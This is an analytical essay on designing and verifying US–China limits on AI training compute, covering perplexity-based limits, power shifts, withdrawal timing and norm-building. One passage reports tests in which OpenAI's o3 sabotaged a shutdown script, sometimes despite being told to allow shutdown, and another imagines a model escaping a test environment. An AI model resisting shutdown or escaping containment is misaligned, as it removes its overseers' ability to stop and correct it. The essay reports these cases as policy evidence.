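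An agreement can count some of the computation used after a model's initial training. The draft treaty includes a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training that starts from an existing model. Compute accounting would also register the computation used to produce answers, since that runs on chips too. But monitors would then have to track everyday AI use, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. Daley concedes that training compute is only a near-term warning sign and that what monitors watch will have to change with the technology.

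In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November 2026 that developers compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

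A perplexity limit deals directly with the erosion problem because it would still apply if a developer found a way to reach the same perplexity with a third of the computation, an improvement that a compute threshold would miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that an employee of the AI testing organisation METR, speaking personally, made this point in favour of the measure.

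Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called on other laboratories to agree on limits and require safeguards before each further step. The proposal concerns companies, but a treaty could use the same measurements.

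Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using pretraining loss as a limit. 凤凰网's Chinese summary, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

The most serious drawback is that the loss does not reflect capability gained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is less capable. Kaplan also thinks that developers could raise a model's measured loss without making it less capable, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push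 companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI's own data support the main objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A change in how the models divide up text may distort the comparison. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, so the measure may be more informative now.

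In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss, using 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If the result applies more widely, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into improvements the cap doesn't cover.

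Comparing companies is more manageable. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would bring them closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI researchers answered that this is easy to adjust for. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

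Perplexity also has a disadvantage as a rule for a treaty between rivals, because measuring it requires running the model, which is the secret its developer most wants to protect, on text the developer has not used in training. An inspector can estimate computation from chips and hours without seeing the model. The companies' debate has mostly overlooked this difference. Inspectors also could not measure the perplexity of a model that the other side had never declared, so monitors would still have to look for hidden chips.

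## How could a shift in power end a compute agreement?

Even if the United States and China could each see the other's large training runs, either government could still leave the agreement because it expected to do better alone. Realists predict this when relative power changes, and in AI it can change within months. An agreement like Daley's, which mainly offers a warning, is especially vulnerable because the warning may be worth much more to one side than to the other.

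### Who gains from a warning?

A warning matters most to a government that expects its rival to reach a dangerous capability first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advance notice would spare a country 20 units of harm, because it could repair its software, protect its networks or hurry its own research. Opening its data centres to monitors does each country 3 units of harm. The leader thinks its rival has a 5 percent chance of getting there first, so it expects the agreement to prevent 1 unit of harm and cause 3. The laggard thinks the leader has a 60 percent chance, so it expects the agreement to prevent 12 units and cause 3. The leader will refuse unless it puts its rival's chances above 15 percent.

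Monitoring would probably also hurt the leader more. Ford (2025), in *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition*, observes that revealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be like giving the weapon to the inspector. Compute records reveal much less, but the leader still has more worth copying.

Either calculation can change. A leader may lose confidence in its lead. DW, for example, describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind. The leader may also want the laggard to feel safe. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that a state losing the race might attack its rival's data centres and accept retaliation against its own if its rival would lose more. Monitoring could calm such a state by showing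 that no decisive breakthrough was near, but could alarm it if one was.

Analysts disagree about how much a lead is worth. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike and the defender can use decoys and isolated networks. Ford quotes a more alarming view from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who write that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. A leader who believes them would be unlikely to give up that advantage for a warning, while one who believes Fearon has less to gain by leaving the agreement and less to fear from staying in it. Mueller advises watching what leaders believe, whether or not it is true.

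China, as the laggard, may also refuse an agreement because a chip registry would expose how it gets its chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of its total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China would have to declare those chips or violate the agreement from the start. It would want a promise that Washington would not use the declarations to close the smuggling routes, and would have reason to doubt that promise.

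### How far ahead is the United States?

American AI models are months ahead of Chinese ones. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the lead at about six months. The article appeared before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, when expectations for a serious AI accord were low. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, an American government test from April 2026, put that Chinese model about eight months behind.

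Test scores can make the gap between Chinese and American AI look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. But a small average difference can hide a large one in a skill that matters militarily. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that in a British and American assessment of hacking ability in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. That gap did not last long either. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the next Kimi model, released in October, roughly matched an American model from June on three simulated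 networks.

The United States is years ahead of China in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. China's overall position is better than Huawei's because it also imports chips. About 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

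Chinese companies have kept up partly by using their chips sparingly. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, a technique called distillation. If so, China's progress depends partly on American progress and on access to American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

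The chip gap would matter more if AI systems took over much of AI research, as the AI Futures Project forecast in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double the speed of research. By the time China's models reach the same level, the United States has made what used to be a year's progress. China is still six months behind by the calendar, but the difference in capability has doubled. The United States could also run more of these models, since it has about seven times as much compute as China, so the six-month lag would probably grow too.

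Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. A seven-month lag therefore represents nearly twice as large a difference in capability as it did in 2023, so a government that measures the lag only in months could miss a shift in power.

Vaynman and Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, doubt that either country will get far enough ahead for long enough to exploit its lead. They point to DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. That is good evidence about 2025 but weak evidence about a period when AI does most of the research.

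Both governments also use export controls to change the balance directly. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In June 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. Since 2023, China has required export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, which it suspended a month later after Trump and Xi met.

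These controls make a compute agreement harder to design. China would probably demand chips in return for accepting limits, and supplying them would shift power towards China. If the United States kept its controls, China would be accepting limits while its rival went on trying to hold it back.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think the whole idea is a category error. In their view AI is an industrial capability, and the competition is over chips, factories, talent and electricity, which no treaty can count and cap like missiles. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

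They also argue that limits would help China, which is behind and could catch up while the United States waited. They expect China to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny chips, tools and cloud access to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

The first argument works well against a treaty on military uses of AI, and Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion. It is weaker against a limit on training compute, which applies whatever the model is for. Dodge and Hochberg say that chip-hours are not amenable to "inspections or ceilings", but the export controls they favor are a ceiling on another country's chips. Those controls work only if officials know where the chips go, so they would need much of the tracking that a treaty would. Dodge and Hochberg also describe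 gaps in the present controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

Whether limits help the country that is behind depends on what they limit. If both countries may train models only up to a fixed size, the United States reaches that size first and stops, and China catches up some months later. Dodge and Hochberg are right about this kind of limit. If both countries freeze their stocks of chips, the United States keeps roughly seven times as much compute as China. That would protect the American lead, so China would have the same reason to refuse a freeze that the Soviet Union had in 1964. An agreement that only requires each side to declare large training runs would slow neither.

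Supporters of limited agreements think the two countries can reach them without being friends. An article in War on the Rocks argues that there is no perfect moment for arms control, and that by waiting for better relations, countries can miss a time when both sides want to avoid some costly or risky part of their competition. Loss of control over AI may be such a risk. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both governments have expressed concern about the technology's dangers. Miles Brundage warns in the RAND collection that racing leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

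Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite evidence for this, from tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They call it incredibly important to control the spread of such systems, but they propose to do this by keeping the systems from rivals, which does nothing about an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory. If such an accident could hurt both countries, the leader's 5 percent in the earlier example is too low, because the leader also needs a warning when its rival is about to act recklessly. The need for that warning is the best reason for a leader to sign, but it will persuade only a leader that takes the danger seriously.

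Realists can also argue for signing while ahead. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the main inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, American bargaining power will decline, and the United States could get better terms now than later. Ford's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*, published by New Paradigms Forum, similarly holds that arms control is in a coma but that strength could help revive it. But a laggard that expects to catch up has a reason to wait, because signing when the leader's position is strongest may get it the worst terms.

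### Limiting the great powers, or everyone else

The United States and China could agree to limit their own training runs, or mainly to keep advanced compute from other countries. Petrovics (2026), in a Quincy Institute brief, draws the same distinction for nuclear weapons between "vertical" agreements, which restrain existing arsenals, and "horizontal" ones, which stop new countries from getting the bomb. Choi would expect an agreement aimed at other countries to last longer, since great powers rarely obey rules that obstruct them but can enforce rules on others.

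Mutual limits would also depend on countries outside the agreement. Petrovics notes that China and other nuclear powers usually stayed out of US–Soviet treaties but kept their forces small enough not to upset the treaties. Outside countries' compute would be harder to leave out of an agreement. By Epoch's figures, about 18 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone outside the United States and China, more than has gone to China. American companies own some of it, and a company that wanted to avoid a limit at home could train a model abroad.

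A regime aimed at other countries could more easily survive a shift in power between the United States and China, because neither would have to accept a limit on itself. The two countries could go on competing and still agree to sell large clusters only to buyers who accept monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe propose a related "cartel" of leading states and companies, with one set of rules for members and stricter ones for everyone else. The cartel would set standards that make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. They think two countries are too few to run it, because other governments and private companies also have significant capabilities.

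The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in two ways. First, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not great powers, but they make the chips, memory and machines that everyone else needs, so they could demand a place among the privileged members. Second, Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. AISI points out that nobody can recall a model after its release, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Withholding chips would therefore achieve little unless China also stopped publishing weights, and publishing them has been central to its companies' strategy.

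Dodge and Hochberg's plan resembles Choi's most durable kind of institution in having one great power at the centre. But its main target is another great power, which has not agreed to the rules and is already working around them.

The second design would also be hard to defend as fair. Under the non-proliferation treaty, the nuclear powers at least promised to share civilian technology and to negotiate disarmament, but India still rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons outside it. AI has many more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so countries would lose more by going without it, and they would see the two largest owners of compute restricting everyone but themselves. Governments that resent a rule have less reason to enforce it, and this kind of regime would depend on enforcement by Malaysian customs officers. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of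 server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern Epoch considers consistent with smuggling.

The two leaders could reduce the resentment by offering other countries monitored cloud access or by accepting some limits themselves. Accepting limits would make the regime fairer but, if Choi is right, also more fragile.

### Terms that might survive a shift

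A treaty cannot prevent a power shift, but it can give a dissatisfied government an alternative to leaving, such as scheduled renegotiations every year or two. Choi attributes the failure of such talks to each side's incentive to bluff about its strength. Compute monitoring might make bluffing harder, because a chip registry measures much of a country's capacity to train new models, though it would not show how good the country's unreleased models were. A fixed date for talks can also force a confrontation, as happened when Japan walked out of the naval conference in 1936.

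Limits could instead adjust by formula. If each country's quota followed its share of registered compute, a rising country would get a larger quota without threatening to leave. But the formula would also give countries a reason to build more chips, so the parties might cap how far a quota could move in a year. A declining country would have to accept in advance that its quota might shrink, which is easiest when neither side knows who will be ahead.

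Short renewable periods would suit a leader that is unwilling to commit itself far into the future. But a government that expects the agreement to lapse next year has little to lose by cheating now. It also matters what happens if a party doesn't respond. New START expired after Washington failed to answer an offer to keep its limits. An agreement that renewed automatically unless a party objected would survive that kind of neglect.

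A long notice period for withdrawal gives the other side time to prepare. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and the non-proliferation treaty requires three. A year would be safer for the other side, but a government that wants to be able to leave quickly might then refuse to sign, or cheat instead of withdrawing. The treaty should keep inspectors in place during the notice period, when their work matters most.

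Finally, each government can prepare its response in advance. It could reserve chips for its own training run, draft export bans, and plan how to protect banks and power grids from a more capable hacking model. Mueller observes that some threats are credible because the country would benefit from carrying them out anyway. A threat to resume training is one of these, though in Iklé's terms resuming only restores the balance. Cutting off chips or rare earths would also punish the violator, but it would do some harm to the country that imposed the cutoff.

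### Would the warning come in time?

Whether a warning helps depends on four lengths of time: how long monitors take to detect a forbidden run, how much notice a departing state must give, how long the run takes, and how long the rival needs to respond. If the run is secret, the warning helps only if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the run. If a state leaves openly and honours the notice period, the rival has that period plus the length of the run to respond.

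Suppose the agreement forbids runs above 10^26 operations, monitors need 60 days to detect one, and the rival needs 150 days to respond, or 60 if it has prepared. At the rough speeds used earlier, the run takes 290 days on 10,000 H100s and 97 days on 30,000. The notice period is 180 days. In the table, day 0 is the day the secret run starts or the day the state gives notice.

| What the violator or leaver does | Run finishes | Response ready | Result |
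|---|---|---|---|
| Secret run on 10,000 chips | Day 290 | Day 210 | 80 days early |
| Secret run on 30,000 chips | Day 97 | Day 210 | 113 days late |
| The same, against a prepared rival | Day 97 | Day 120 | 23 days late |
| Gives notice, waits 180 days, then uses 30,000 chips | Day 277 | Day 150 | 127 days early |
| Gives notice and starts on 30,000 chips at once | Day 97 | Day 150 | 53 days late |
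| The same, against a prepared rival | Day 97 | Day 60 | 37 days early |

An unprepared rival would be 53 days late in responding to a secret run on 30,000 chips, even if monitors detected it instantly. A prepared rival would be in time if monitors found the run within 37 days. Requiring notice before exit helps a great deal if the departing state respects the notice period. If that state starts training immediately, the requirement doesn't help, so the other side should then be free to suspend its own obligations at once.

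These numbers make the monitors' job look easier than it would be. With 100,000 H100s the run would take 29 days, and that many chips is less than half a percent of what Epoch estimates Nvidia will produce in 2026. More efficient training would also shorten the run. A real agreement would need a higher threshold or much faster detection.

Realists can also use the example to predict which power shifts are dangerous. When one side can put 30,000 chips on a run instead of 10,000, the other side's response arrives 113 days late instead of 80 days early, even though nobody has broken a rule and the inspectors are as good as before. The country that can no longer respond in time then has a reason to demand new terms or leave, and its rival has more to gain from cheating. If China went from 10,000 chips to 12,000, the run would take about 240 days and the response would still arrive a month early,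 so a realist should expect the agreement to survive.

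## Can limits on AI compute become an internalised norm?

A constructivist would question the timing example's assumption that each government would cheat or leave as soon as it gained by doing so. If officials and engineers came to regard a secret training run as something no responsible country does, some would refuse to take part even when it would put their country ahead, and monitors would have fewer violations to find. There is little sign yet that the people who run large data centres think this way about compute, but several governments and companies now promote rules that could lead to such a norm.

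A compute threshold is a poor candidate for an internalised norm. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states at war have generally complied with complete bans better than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, partly because a simple rule makes the weapon easier to stigmatise. A limit of 10^26 operations is simple to state, but it would have to fall every year as training became more efficient, and people can hardly take for granted a number that keeps changing. The practices that accompany the limit are more promising. They include declaring large training runs, letting outsiders check the work, reporting serious incidents and keeping humans in control of AI.

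### Who would have to hold the norm?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Most of the people who could break a compute agreement therefore work outside government. In both the United States and China, at least four groups would need to internalise the norm.

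| Group | What they would have to take for granted | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | A rival may ask about a large training run and deserves a true answer | Training in secrecy, hope of an advantage |
| Laboratory staff | Nobody helps with an undeclared run | Competition, loyalty to the company or the country |
| Cloud operators | They know roughly what their largest customers are training | Customers' confidentiality |
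| Chip makers | Every advanced chip has a recorded destination | Sales |

Laboratory staff may matter most, because a secret run needs them. Suppose it takes 50 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent. If each has only a 0.2 percent chance, that falls to about 10 percent. In the earlier repeated game, with a gain from cheating of 4, a detection rate of 22 percent was enough for deterrence, so even a modest norm among staff could raise detection enough to deter cheating. But a government would pick its most loyal people for such a project, and an engineer who told a foreign inspectorate might go to prison.

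Most of the evidence about these groups concerns their leaders. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has over 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, but a founder's signature is weak evidence of what the company's engineers would do under pressure. The signs are worse among chip makers. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown.

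### What governments had said by December 2026

Official language has changed quickly. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, signed a statement in Paris calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The summit that produced the statement paid little attention to AI's dangers. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes companies presenting their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

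Twenty-one months later, governments and companies again signed a declaration in Paris, and this one lists loss of control over AI among the risks. The Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose what their models can do and to maintain a way of shutting them down, even during training. It is much weaker on outside checks. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could agree to this without changing anything it does. The declaration does not mention compute or call on anyone to announce a training run.

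Even verification's place in the Paris Call is uncertain. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both name verification as an area that urgently needs results, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The omission may be an editing slip or may reflect disagreement.

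Canada listed six states as signatories, and the Dutch list, published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States or China, although *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. The article also notes that Google and Meta are missing. Microsoft is the only very large cloud operator among the signatories, and no major chip maker signed. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point, a third of all states, would be about 64, or 43 more than the countries behind the September call. For a compute agreement, the participation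 of the United States and China matters more than that of those 43.

Britain wants the G20, which it will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its principles: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

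For now the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has only asked companies to be transparent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. That is defensible, since most leading developers are based abroad, but it means Britain is asking other countries to accept rules that it has not yet written into its own law. It has committed another £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting public services. This pays for the ability to check others and does not require Britain to give anything up.

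Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, called for a framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Norms at this stage depend on a few persistent campaigners, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

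A norm of limiting compute would compete with demands for wider access to it. Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments with almost no compute are unlikely to see restraint as a virtue, and may take a proposed limit as an attempt to keep them poor. A rule requiring the very largest runs to be declared would offend them less than a rule about who may own chips.

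### China and the United States

Some of China's public statements sound favourable to limits on AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But the Initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, which is partly a complaint about American export controls. China and the United States also disagree about how large a role the United Nations should have and which values the rules should reflect (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

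China gives up little by supporting rules made through the United Nations while Washington resists them. It would give up much more by letting foreigners count the chips in a Chinese data centre, which it has not offered to do. In Johnston's account, social influence led China to sign the test ban. The same influence could work for AI, but it will be weak as long as China can point to an American refusal.

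The American administration objects to regulation in general. Vice-President JD Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that too much of it could paralyse the industry. In September 2026 President Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This does not quite rule out a compute agreement, because a government can refuse to regulate its own companies and still want to know what China is training. But a declaration system needs American companies to file accurate reports, and it is hard to see who would make them do so without regulation.

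The United States and China do share one declared norm. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Neither had much reason to want such a system, so the promise required little sacrifice. Lamberth and Scharre write that a rival probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control. Outsiders therefore probably cannot tell whether the norm restrains either government.

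Binding rules provide better evidence than speeches. European Union law requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training, or when they know that it will. A norm could grow from routine declarations like this, though companies may comply only because of the fines. The American reporting rule of 2023 had a threshold ten times as high and ended when a new president revoked the order behind it. Any habits it had created among officials were too weak to save it.

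### A commitment that depended on rivals

Anthropic is a test case for whether a developer has internalised a limit it set for itself. In September 2023 it published a policy committing it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause on its own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. According to *Time*, the company would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

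Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said that tests of dangerous capabilities were harder to interpret than it had hoped, and that governments had acted slowly.

Critics think Anthropic gave up the promise when it began to matter. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

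Earlier versions of the policy partly support the critics. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 revision let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. By 2026, ordinary competition was enough to justify loosening the restrictions. The exceptions widened as the policy began to constrain the company, which suggests that the company had not internalised it.

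But Anthropic did keep other parts of the policy even when they were burdensome. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company could also say that it had internalised the aim of reducing risk and had given up a method that no longer served that aim. Deciding between these readings would require access to the company's internal discussions from before February 2026. Its public explanation is weak evidence, for the same reason that a government's is.

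Restraint that depends on what rivals do is also normal. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was the key to compliance and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare". Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on poison gas only on condition that it would stop binding them if others broke it. A company in a commercial race is unlikely to behave better than states at war. But monitoring could show it that its competitors were keeping to a limit, and it might then keep to one too. OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on perplexity likewise depends on other laboratories joining.

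### Practising before there is anything to limit

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreed limits. For compute, the simplest would be a routine declaration, in which the American and Chinese governments could exchange a monthly list of the largest training runs their companies had finished and the rounded amount of computation each used. After a year or two they could begin listing runs before they started. Since nothing would be forbidden, an official who discovered a mistake in the list would have little reason to hide it.

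Chinese developers might find it easier to declare their compute than American ones. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model stated that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, while leading American companies have usually kept such figures private. Declarations would be becoming a habit if they still arrived on time when relations were bad, and if governments corrected their own errors before anyone complained. Russia set a partial precedent in 2023 when it suspended New START but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, although it also had its own interest in avoiding false alarms.

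A shared definition of an AI incident would help officials in different countries describe the same problem. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked September's Security Council meeting for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted better systems for classifying incidents. The Paris Call promises to work towards a shared definition. Some cases will be hard to classify. If a model escapes from a test environment and does no harm, for example, one laboratory may record an incident while another may record a successful test.

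American and Chinese reviewers could each classify the same hundred anonymised cases, then discuss their disagreements. Agreeing on how to classify incidents would be only a first step. A norm of reporting would be taking hold if developers disclosed incidents that nobody else had discovered, so the number of reported incidents should rise at first. Developers who report only what newspapers have already printed are managing their reputations rather than following a norm.

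Joint technical exercises would focus on the verification instruments. The INF Treaty's inspectors also used a neutron detector to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz stress that trained experts on either side could check such measurements against objective standards. They see no comparable method yet for judging whether an AI system is dangerous. Counting computation is closer to the missile case because it concerns chips, power and time. In a joint exercise of the kind Daley recommends, a host team could run declared jobs on a few hundred older chips and hide undeclared jobs among them for a visiting team to find. The teams would then swap roles.

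Camp and Bachman, writing for Sandia National Laboratories, want more technical experts in unofficial US–China dialogues and suggest that Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center help run them. A joint exercise would succeed technically if both teams published the same error rates. It would achieve more if scientists later defended those figures at home when their own government found them inconvenient.

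Exchanges between inspectors could come next, but AI does not yet have an international inspectorate. The closest equivalents are government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which Burnham has offered to open to other countries. Their staff could spend several months working in one another's teams. Host governments will suspect spying, so the exchanges could start among allies and at civilian sites. The aim would be a profession with its own standards of evidence. It would exist once inspectors were willing to report that a rival had complied even when their own government would have preferred an accusation, and once newcomers who had never met the founders did the same.

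Exercises like these can also become a substitute for doing anything, as in Mantilla's account of governments that defuse pressure with weak compromises. Lamberth and Scharre still favour starting with easy agreements, such as rules for encounters between uncrewed ships. They observe that one success often leads to another and think the landmine ban probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

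### Is there time?

AI may change too fast for any of this to work. Burnham says that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). In July a United Nations scientific panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

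A norm can also form around too narrow a rule. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording allowed. Similarly, engineers who had learned to declare every large pretraining run might feel no duty to declare reinforcement learning.

One answer is to tie the norm to a purpose. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to blind people and does not specify how powerful a laser may be, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it successful so far. A duty to tell others before building a system more capable than any existing one would also still apply if methods changed, although outsiders would find a purpose or a forecast of capability harder to check than a chip count. Lamberth and Scharre also note that states have managed to ban some weapons in advance,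 partly because armed forces did not yet rely on them. Armed forces and companies already rely on AI, but they may not yet rely on keeping their largest training runs secret.

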